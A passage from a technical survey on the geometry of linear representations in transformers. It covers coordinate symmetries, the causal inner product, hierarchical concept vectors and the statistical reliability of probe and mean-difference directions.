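According to Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, the changes that remain possible with RMSNorm are a rotation or reflection and an overall scaling, both the same in every layer. These preserve cosines, including cosines between vectors from different layers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the rotations on a model with 200 million parameters by multiplying every matrix that touches the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

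Two details of normalisation affect how to compute the cosine:

- **Gains.** After the division, many models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay as separate parameters, in general only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates are possible. Full rotations become possible again once the gains are folded into the next weight matrix. Both preserve the dot product in the stream itself. But folding changes the activations that a researcher records after the gains, so cosines taken there can depend on how the software stores the model.
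- **Centring.** LayerNorm, the other common type, subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on anything that reads through LayerNorm. The ordinary dot product still counts this component, so it makes sense to subtract each vector's average before computing a cosine.

With these precautions, the cosine between a probe and a steering vector in the residual stream is the same for all the equivalent sets of weights described above. It is therefore well defined, but not necessarily the right measure. The inner product with M = Σ_W^-1 is also the same across these sets of weights, because the covariance rotates and scales with the activations.

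The architecture's use of ordinary length also seems to matter little for performance. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the division in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with division by a fixed number, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. On a filtered text dataset, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, depending on model size. On the unfiltered version, a few sequences raised the largest model's average loss to 130. Everything in such a model reads the stream linearly, so the stream can again be transformed by any invertible matrix, and the ordinary cosine is no longer well defined. The fine-tuned models are internally similar to the originals but not identical, so this is only indirect evidence about the original GPT-2.

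### Neurons, queries and keys

The ordinary dot product is less justified elsewhere in the transformer. An attention head computes a query vector q for the token it is updating and a key vector k for each token it might attend to, then scores each pair by q^T k. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix A and all keys by A^-T leaves every score unchanged, so queries and keys are related in the same way as readouts and displacements.

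| Where the activation comes from | Changes that leave the outputs the same | Is the ordinary cosine preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | one rotation or reflection and one scale, shared by all layers | yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | the same, on centred activations | yes, after centring |
| Neurons in a ReLU layer | reordering, and a separate positive scale for each neuron | no |
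| Queries and keys | any invertible matrix, with the matching inverse on the other side | no |
| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | a separate rotation and scale for each pair of coordinates | no |
| Values (the information a head passes on) | any invertible matrix | no |

The two-channel example can happen exactly with ReLU neurons. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger but leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x). According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), this rescaling does not preserve the outputs with GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

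Rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key, restricts the changes, but those that remain can still alter the cosine. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) and Yao and colleagues derive the same group of remaining changes. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first pair of coordinates in every key and dividing that pair by 3 in every query preserves all the attention scores, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8.

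This matters in practice for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys with high cosine similarity to other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that produce identical outputs. They dispute only that key cosines can explain what the model computes, not that the method works well.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one specific set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about the model researchers have. But they ask anyone who draws a more general conclusion from that geometry to show that it is stable across training runs. Kim's results suggest that researchers can't assume this stability, because standard optimisers treat equivalent weights differently. He rescaled matched pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 124 million parameters, which barely changed its loss, and then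 resumed training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than without rescaling.

### Comparisons that hold in any coordinates

The product of a readout and a displacement is the same in all coordinates. For a probe and a mean difference, w^T Δμ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes. For a steering vector, w^T δ is the amount by which adding δ raises the probe's score. Dividing by the within-class standard deviation of the score removes the arbitrary length of w:

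w^T δ / √(w^T Σ_W w)

In the two-channel example, adding (1, 0) raises the score along (1, 2) by 1. The standard deviation of that score is 0.65, so the shift is about 1.5 standard deviations, whatever units are used. This measures how steering affects the probe's score, and the model's behaviour may respond differently.

Comparing two probes with each other also requires an inner product, and there the data covariance is a natural choice:

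w_1^T Σ_h w_2 / √(w_1^T Σ_h w_1 · w_2^T Σ_h w_2)

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the activations, is the correlation between their scores, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.45, but with classes of equal size their scores have a correlation of 0.90.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested the covariance-weighted cosine on 24 datasets and three language models. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on another, and compared it with a probe trained on the second dataset. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine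 explained between 6% and 72%.

The strong relationship partly follows from how the two measures are defined. Ying and colleagues prove that, for classes of equal size with Gaussian scores, both AUROC and the weighted cosine depend on the transferred probe only through its d' on the new data. When they used a mean difference instead of a trained probe as the reference, the share of variance explained fell to 79%. The method also needs labelled examples from the new dataset.

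Two displacements can be compared by their effect on the readouts that the model actually uses. Yao and colleagues do this for keys. They define the distance between k_1 and k_2 by

distance² = (k_1 − k_2)^T Ω (k_1 − k_2)

where Ω is the average of qq^T over the queries that the head computes. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, so it is the same for all equivalent sets of weights. If the queries spread equally in all directions, it reduces to ordinary distance up to a constant factor.

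## Does any inner product make the read and write directions coincide?

At the last layer of a language model, we know exactly which readouts the model uses. The model stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y, and it scores y as a candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of γ(y) with the final activation. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) use these vectors to build a "causal inner product", which turns a concept's read direction into its write direction if several assumptions hold.

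### Reading and writing at the last layer

Call the final activation for a text x its context embedding, λ(x). The probability of the next token is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)^T γ(y))

and the omitted constant cancels when one compares two tokens:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ^T (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The difference between two unembedding vectors is therefore a readout, and a change in λ is a displacement.

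Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and specify it with pairs of words that differ only in that respect. For male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The concept has an unembedding representation γ̄ if the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄ for every pair. The log-odds within any pair then equal λ^T γ̄ times a positive number that depends on the pair, so γ̄ works as a probe vector. A trained probe could still differ from γ̄, which depends only on the word pairs. For example, if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, the probe could use the language as a clue to sex.

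The write direction depends on which other concepts should stay unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not. Now take two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that differ in the odds of a female word but not in the odds of any separable concept. If the differences λ_1 − λ_0 for all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector λ̄, that vector is the concept's embedding representation. For a concept W and every concept Z separable from it, the paper proves that

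λ̄_W^T γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W^T γ̄_Z = 0

Adding λ̄_W to the context embedding therefore raises the log-odds of W and leaves those of Z alone.

Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, the read directions are γ̄_W = (1, 0) for male⇒female and γ̄_Z = (0.6, 0.8) for English⇒French. The write direction for male⇒female must be orthogonal to γ̄_Z, so λ̄_W = (0.8, −0.6), and its cosine with γ̄_W is 0.8. Steering with γ̄_W would raise the French log-odds by 0.6 for every 1 it added to the female log-odds. The read and write directions for male⇒female differ here because the two concepts' read directions aren't orthogonal, regardless of how the activations are distributed.

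*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) relies on the same arrangement in its theory of feature storage. Linear probes recover the features "cat" and "happy" perfectly, even if the vectors that represent them overlap, as long as the cat probe is orthogonal to the happy vector and the happy probe is orthogonal to the cat vector.

### The inner product that joins them

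The next-token probabilities don't determine the ordinary dot product between two unembedding representations. As with queries and keys, multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A^-T can change that dot product but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by a requirement on meaning instead. Causally separable concepts should be orthogonal, so they look for a matrix M with

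γ̄_W^T M γ̄_Z = 0 for every separable pair W and Z

The main theorem then takes one line. The vector Mγ̄_W has a dot product of zero with every γ̄_Z and a positive one with γ̄_W. Those are the two conditions on the write direction, so Mγ̄_W is λ̄_W, up to length. In the example,

M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), and turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1.25), the write direction for French. If one also multiplies all the unembedding vectors by M^1/2 and all the context embeddings by M^-1/2, each concept's read and write directions become the same vector.

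Finding M from its definition would take read directions for thousands of concepts. The paper's shortcut starts from the observation that learning that a random vocabulary word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. It therefore assumes that, over words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the scores λ̄_W^T γ and λ̄_Z^T γ are uncorrelated for separable concepts. Let G be a matrix whose columns are the read directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length 1 under M. Orthogonality gives G^T M G = I, and the lack of correlation makes G^T M Cov(γ) M G diagonal, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Together these give

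G^T Cov(γ)^-1 G = D

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Setting D = I gives M = Cov(γ)^-1, and so

λ̄_W = Cov(γ)^-1 γ̄_W

Under this inner product, the squared length of a displacement δ is δ^T Cov(γ) δ, which is the variance across the vocabulary of the change in a token's score. A displacement that raised every score equally would therefore have length zero, and it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

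The result depends on all of the following assumptions:

- The activation comes from the last layer, where the softmax formula applies.
- A concept has two values, and the next token alone determines which value it takes.
- All the word pairs for a concept differ by positive multiples of one vector.
- Each concept has d − 1 others that are separable from it and that, together with it, span the space.
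- A single inner product exists that makes every separable pair orthogonal.
- For the explicit formula, d concepts are all separable from one another, their read directions span the space, and the scores along their write directions are uncorrelated over a uniformly sampled vocabulary.

The fourth and sixth are demanding. The experiments use LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, which has d = 4,096, but they cover only 27 concepts. Uniform sampling is also a choice, and it gives a rare word fragment as much influence on the covariance as "the".

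Even if all the assumptions hold, the d entries of D remain free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. Changing D affects only the lengths of the write vectors for the d concepts in G, but it can change the write direction of a concept that mixes them. In the example, M gives a concept with the read direction γ̄_W + γ̄_Z = (1.6, 0.8) the write direction (1, 0.5). Another causal inner product, which weights the French component four times as heavily, gives (1, 4.25). Similarities between concepts that are not separable also depend on D.

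### Two different inverse covariances

Fisher's rule is easy to confuse with the causal inner product because both use an inverse covariance and papers call both operations whitening. Fisher's rule whitens the activations, while the causal inner product whitens only the unembedding vectors.

| | Σ_W^-1 | Cov(γ)^-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | labelled activations | the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary |
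| Input | a displacement, Δμ | a readout, γ̄ |
| Output | a readout, w | a displacement, λ̄ |
| Property of the output | largest separation d' between the classes | no effect on separable concepts |
| Changes with the dataset | yes | no |
| Layers | any | last |

Converting a readout into a displacement with Cov(γ)^-1 and then back with Σ_W^-1 recovers the direction of every readout only if Σ_W is a multiple of Cov(γ)^-1. In that case, the activations vary most along the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary least. The theorem's assumptions do not require this.

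The two ways to convert a readout into a displacement, Σ_h γ̄ and Cov(γ)^-1 γ̄, agree if the same concepts vary independently in the vocabulary and in the text that the activations come from. Park and colleagues assume independence only for the vocabulary, and note that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text.

Suppose that activations in some collection of text vary along λ̄_W = (0.8, −0.6) and λ̄_Z = (0, 1) with equal variance, and that the two components have a correlation of 0.5 because the French passages are more often about women. Multiplying the readout (1, 0) by the activation covariance gives a multiple of λ̄_W + 0.5λ̄_Z = (0.8, −0.1). Adding this vector raises the female log-odds by 0.8 and the French log-odds by 0.4, while adding λ̄_W raises the female log-odds by 0.8 and leaves the French log-odds unchanged. The vector (0.8, −0.1) accurately describes how activations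 in that collection change with the female score, but it is a poor choice for changing only the sex of the subject.

### Tests in LLaMA-2

The 27 concepts include verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries, pairs of languages and word frequency, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. Park and colleagues estimated each read direction as the average difference within its pairs. To check that a common direction exists, they left out one pair at a time and projected it onto the direction estimated from the rest. For every concept except thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats"), the left-out pairs aligned with that direction much more strongly than 100,000 random pairs did. The researchers excluded pairs containing a word of more than one token, such as "princess", but the estimates are still noisy because some tokens also form part of other words. The French "est", for example, is also the start of "estuary".

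On LLaMA-2, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, Cov(γ)^-1. The clearest exceptions were within two groups of related concepts, ten about verbs and four about languages. The ordinary dot product did nearly as well, which surprised the researchers, although it gave word frequency a high similarity with many separable concepts and did not show the relation between English⇒French and the other language pairs. On the smaller Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary dot product did not. This difference between models is better evidence for the causal inner product than the LLaMA-2 heatmap alone.

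The read directions also worked as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction separated random French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not.

To test the write directions, the researchers used 15 contexts in which the model's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". They added αλ̄, raising α from 0 to 0.4. The male⇒female vector raised "queen" relative to "king" but did not change "King" relative to "king". The lower⇒upper vector raised "King" relative to "king" but did not change "queen" relative to "king", and French⇒Spanish changed neither. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely word from α = 0.2 upwards.

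These steering results add less evidence than they seem to. At the last layer, adding αλ̄ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αλ̄^T (γ("queen") − γ("king")), which is the same in every context, so the 15 contexts are not 15 separate tests, and the lack of side effects on "King" largely restates the orthogonality in the heatmap. The paper also checks that scores along the write directions are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, but this is not independent evidence either, because with M = Cov(γ)^-1 the covariance of the two scores equals the inner product of the two read directions.

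### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, so pairs of contrasting words can't define them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts. It requires that adding the animal vector raise the probability of an animal word without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. Then, with a suitable origin, every animal word has the same dot product with the vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. If "cat" and "dog" had different dot products, adding the vector would favour one of them.

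The common dot product gives each vector a natural length, so one can add and subtract them. The contrast mammal⇒bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the four vectors. In the shared coordinates, a hierarchy appears as right angles, so the animal vector is orthogonal to both the mammal vector minus the animal vector and the contrast mammal⇒bird.

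The researchers tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they whitened the unembedding vectors and applied a variant of Fisher's rule to 70% of the words to get a vector. After scaling, the held-out 30% had projections near 1 on this vector, and random words had projections near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0.

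They then added the vector for a contrast between two general categories and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words, both for that contrast and for a more specific one:

| Vector added | Change for the contrast itself | More specific contrast | Change for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
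| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory, but the standard deviations (after the ± signs) show that individual pairs still shift by about 1 in either direction. The vector therefore leaves the specific contrast unchanged only on average. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

### Orthogonality where it should not appear

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry would appear for almost any set of words. It reports that rerunning the published code on categories of emotion left joy words spread around zero along the sadness axis, where negative values were expected. Five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same right angles and polytopes, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

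Their explanation is that whitening makes the vectors as orthogonal as possible. In a model with six tokens, a to f, and at least six dimensions, whitening gives each token its own axis. If a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant", the blegg vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of the blegg vector with the difference between the two is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, just as the theorem requires of a real hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. Polytopes are no more informative, because in so many dimensions a point almost never falls inside the solid spanned by a few others.

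In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, a shorter version of the critique, one of the original authors replied that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a joy vector. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. The original authors also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites, since some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics still worried about steering, because subtracting a sadness vector that is not opposed to joy would not make a text joyful.

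New control experiments settle part of the dispute. In the revised WordNet study, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved well away from zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the right angles. Shuffled unembeddings still produced them, because the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal", as in the six-token example. When the researchers estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, which breaks the exact subset relation, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the hierarchy of meanings contributes to the right angles. It doesn't support the claim about polytopes, where the reply describes the contribution as defining vectors with a length.

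Whitening produces many right angles anyway, so a right angle between two separable concepts is weak evidence for the causal inner product. The similarities that remain after whitening, such as those among the language pairs, are stronger evidence.

It is also unclear what the right angles mean. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that computes one vector per word from such statistics, the leading principal components separate broad WordNet categories and later ones separate finer categories. The same pattern appears in language models. On this account, the approximate orthogonality follows from word statistics and does not require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

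Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps the shared coordinates but objects to defining "animal" as a set of words, and instead defines a concept by its attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the concept is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds.

### Longer concepts and earlier layers

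Single-token pairs limit the theory to concepts that one word can express. This excludes truth, for example, because no single token in "The earth is flat" makes the sentence false. A pair can also represent several concepts at once, as "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng (2025) raise both objections in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* and use pairs of prompts instead.

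Their method starts from the activation differences δ_1, …, δ_k between positive and negative prompts, maps them into shared coordinates with a matrix Ψ, and scales each to length 1. They assume that the resulting directions scatter symmetrically around the true concept direction, following the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions. The maximum-likelihood estimate, converted back to the original coordinates, is

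λ̂ ∝ Σ δ_i / ‖Ψδ_i‖

The method was tried with Ψ = I and with Ψ = Cov(γ)^1/2, the map that corresponds to the causal inner product. In both cases, Ψ only sets the weight of each pair's difference. With Ψ = I, each difference is divided by its length, so (3, 4) and (1, 0) give (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8), compared with (4, 4) for the plain sum. For any Ψ, the estimate is a reweighted mean difference and therefore a displacement, so the method does not test whether read and write directions coincide.

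In LLaMA-2 chat models, both versions pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference, especially from the middle layers onwards, even with only six examples. All three were further from the first principal component. Nguyen and Leng attribute the agreement between the two versions to the matrix of token vectors. Its singular values lie in a narrow range, apart from the most extreme 1% at each end, so Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity for most directions. This would also explain why the ordinary dot product worked so well on LLaMA-2 in the earlier experiments. A model such as Gemma would give a sharper test.

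On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, the new estimate reached 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% accuracy on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, compared with 58.2%, 54.2% and 69.8% for the principal component. At the last layer, the new estimate moved the odds of "queen" and "King" in the intended directions, while the principal component moved them the opposite way. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so some of that failure may come from how the researchers oriented it.

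Of the evidence here, the comparison across layers comes closest to a test at middle layers, but it concerns the estimate, not the theorem. Park and colleagues leave intermediate activations to future work, and the later WordNet study states that whitening with the unembedding matrix works only at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list a related open problem: theory explains why linear representations arise at the last layer, but experiments find stronger ones in the middle layers.

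At a middle layer, attention heads and neurons in every later layer read the activation, so a counterpart of Cov(γ) would have to include their readouts as well as the unembedding vectors, much as Yao and colleagues' distance between keys averages over a head's queries. Those later layers are nonlinear, so the same displacement can change the log-odds of "queen" by different amounts in different contexts, which can't happen at the last layer.

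## How do sample size, regularisation and correlated concepts shift the estimates?

The formulas so far use the true class means and covariances. Researchers have to estimate these from a sample, often a few dozen or a few hundred activations with thousands of coordinates each. A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but not the error that arises when the two classes also differ in other properties.

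### More coordinates than examples

Fisher's rule, w = Σ_W^-1 Δμ, requires the inverse of the within-class covariance. With n examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most n − 2 dimensions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains each probe on 32 pairs of texts (64 examples) in a 2,048-dimensional space. The estimated covariance has zero variance along at least 1,986 dimensions, so it has no inverse.

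Four examples in two dimensions show the effect. The positive examples are (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the negative ones are (−1, −2) and (−3, 0). The class means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so Δμ = (4, 2). The readout (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, which gives 3 for both positive examples and −3 for both negative ones. With no scatter within either class, its separation d' is infinite on these four examples, but it would almost certainly be finite on new ones.

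Logistic regression doesn't invert a covariance, but it has the same problem when data is scarce. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, some set of weights can usually produce any chosen scores for the examples, so even random labels are separable. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument for dimensions far above the number of examples. Once some w separates the classes, doubling it raises the probability of every correct label, so the training loss keeps falling as w grows without limit.

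The direction of w still settles down. As Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved, gradient descent without a penalty approaches the direction of the maximum-margin separator, which solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i w^T h_i ≥ 1 for every example i

where y_i is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. An example with a score of s on the correct side contributes a gradient of size about exp(−s). As w grows, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the sum, and w becomes a combination of the examples nearest the boundary. With the four examples above, the conditions are w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is (1/3, 1/3), which points along (1, 1) and not along Δμ. The cosine between the two is 0.95 here.

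The probe's direction approaches this limit very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance to the limiting direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. Two researchers who stop training an unpenalised probe at different times can therefore get different directions with almost equal losses. Soudry and colleagues add that other optimisers, such as Adam, can have a different limit. Treating the constant c as an extra coordinate can also change w, because it adds c² to the quantity that the margin problem minimises.

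### A strong penalty turns the probe towards Δμ

Most probes have a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² on their weights. Its effect follows from the gradient of the loss at w = 0. With classes of equal size, the probe there assigns probability 1/2 to every example, so each positive example contributes −h/2 to the gradient and each negative example contributes h/2. Averaging over all the examples gives

gradient at w = 0: −¼μ₊ + ¼μ₋ = −¼Δμ

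A strong penalty keeps w close to zero, where this gradient has barely changed. At the minimum it has to cancel the gradient of the penalty, αw, so

w ≈ Δμ / (4α)

Under a heavy penalty, the probe points along the mean difference, Δμ. In the four-example case, this direction is (2, 1). As the penalty approaches zero, the direction approaches (1, 1), and intermediate penalties give directions in between. Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty because the first step of gradient descent from zero also goes along Δμ.

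This limit depends on the coordinates used for training. Many researchers first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ_j. A strong penalty then produces weights of Δμ_j / σ_j² in the original coordinates, which can point in a very different direction from Δμ.

Software also often uses the inverse strength C = 1/(αn) as its setting instead of α. With C = 1, the penalty α is 1/60 for 60 examples and 1/20,000 for 20,000 examples, so two papers that both report "logistic regression with C = 1" may have used penalties that differ by a factor of more than 300. Their probe directions can then differ partly because of the penalties, even if neither probe is wrong.

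A heavy penalty can be the best choice for classification. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) discusses an earlier result that for two Gaussian classes of equal size, the best penalty is infinite at every sample size. If the scatter is the same in all directions, the ideal classifier points along Δμ, so a lighter penalty only lets the probe fit noise. If the classes differ in size, the best penalty is finite. For uneven scatter, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) analyses the angle between the ideal weights Σ_W^-1 Δμ and a regularised estimate as dimension and sample size grow together. It measures the angle using the inner product defined by the covariance rather than the ordinary dot product.

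These effects can be large in language models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and computes directions for the outcome using the mean difference, Fisher's rule and logistic regression. Fisher's rule and logistic regression would agree in the ideal case, but the average absolute cosine between them across layers was only 0.296. It was 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.022 between the mean difference and Fisher's rule. The last figure is close to chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016. All three directions still separated the classes cleanly. Limited data, the penalty and unequal class covariances can each cause such a gap.

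### Would a new sample give the same vector?

The noise in a mean difference is easy to estimate when the examples come in pairs. Let δ_i be the difference between the two activations in pair i, so that Δμ is the average of the δ_i. Let V be the variance of the δ_i around that average, summed over all coordinates. An estimate from N pairs has an expected squared error of V/N, and in a high-dimensional space the errors of two independent estimates are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore about

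1 / (1 + V / (N‖Δμ‖²))

If V is ten times ‖Δμ‖², two sets of 30 pairs give a cosine of 0.75 and two sets of 250 pairs give 0.96.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this cosine for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They repeatedly split 15 topics into two groups, of 28 and 32 pairs, then computed a mean difference and trained a probe on each group. The table gives some of the results for the last-token activation. The accuracy is for a separate probe trained on ten other topics at the same layer.

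| Model and language | Cosine between halves, mean difference | Cosine between halves, probe weights | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, English | 0.88 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B, English | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa | 0.76 | 0.29 | 81% |
| AfroLlama, Hausa | 0.59 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba | 0.22 | 0.12 | 63% |

The mean difference was more reproducible than the probe direction in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of extracting the activation, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers where mean differences agreed best and fixed the probes' penalty at C = 1. But the 12B model's English results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a reproducible direction, since many different boundaries can separate the same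 two classes.

Probes trained on more data are more stable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained five versions of each probe, and the least similar pair had a median cosine above 0.8. The pattern Σ_h w was as stable as the mean difference. Each task had about 70,000 activations in LLaMA 3.1 8B before the researchers balanced the classes. However, any two of the five training sets shared three-quarters of their data, so probes trained on independent samples would probably agree less. Cross-validation chose each probe's penalty from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000, so some of the variation may come from different penalties.

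Bootstrap tests have the same weakness. The study of moral knowledge resamples its 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and calls a direction stable if its average cosine with the full-data direction exceeds 0.8. Each resample contains about 64% of the original pairs, so this test is easier to pass than a comparison of two separate halves.

*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports median bootstrap cosines close to 1 for nearly all the chemical properties it probes. It warns that these high cosines don't show that the directions are free of confounds, which are other properties that vary with the label. A direction that mostly tracks a confound can be just as reproducible.

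### The mean difference contains every feature that differs

Under the additive picture, h ≈ b + Σ f_j d_j. Averaging over each class and subtracting removes the baseline b and leaves

Δμ = Σ_j Δf_j d_j

where Δf_j is the average value of feature j in the positive class minus its average in the negative class. If approving reviews are also longer, Δμ includes the vector for length, in proportion to the difference in average length. Collecting more reviews of the same kind only estimates this mixture more precisely.

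A probe can handle a confound better or worse than the mean difference, depending on how much each feature varies within the classes. Take two features with orthogonal vectors, the concept and a confound, whose averages differ between the classes by 3 and 2. The mean difference is (3, 2), and its cosine with the concept is 0.83. If the features vary independently within the classes, Fisher's rule divides each entry by that feature's within-class variance:

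- If the concept has variance 1 and the confound has variance 10, the probe is (3, 0.2) and its cosine with the concept is 0.998. The confound is an unreliable clue to the label, so the probe almost ignores it.
- If the variances are the other way round, the probe is (0.3, 2) and its cosine with the concept is 0.15. The confound now predicts the label better than the concept does.

The second case can easily arise when researchers build a dataset from templates, because a word or format that always accompanies one label hardly varies within a class.

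One way to look for confounds is to predict the label without using activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* did this with the type of constraint in the instructions, the two styles in conflict and the direction of the conflict. These three features alone predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where chance is 0.50. In the same paper, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. This is a useful check against overfitting, but it can't detect a confound, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the confound.

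### Contrast pairs and opposite datasets

Contrast pairs are examples that match in everything except the concept, such as two messages about the same topic. Features that are equal in both members of every pair have Δf_j = 0, so they drop out of the mean difference. Pairing helps by balancing the other features between the classes. Once the examples are chosen, shuffling the negative ones among the pairs leaves the mean difference unchanged.

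Pairing examples doesn't remove a feature that changes with the concept within each pair. Said and colleagues tested for one such feature by computing a second direction that separates long messages from short ones. In the second layer of AfroLlama, using Yoruba activations averaged over all tokens, the sentiment directions from separate topics agreed closely, with a cosine of 0.94, but the absolute cosine between the sentiment and length directions was 0.997. The researchers excluded any layer where this overlap was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for that combination of model, language and averaging method.

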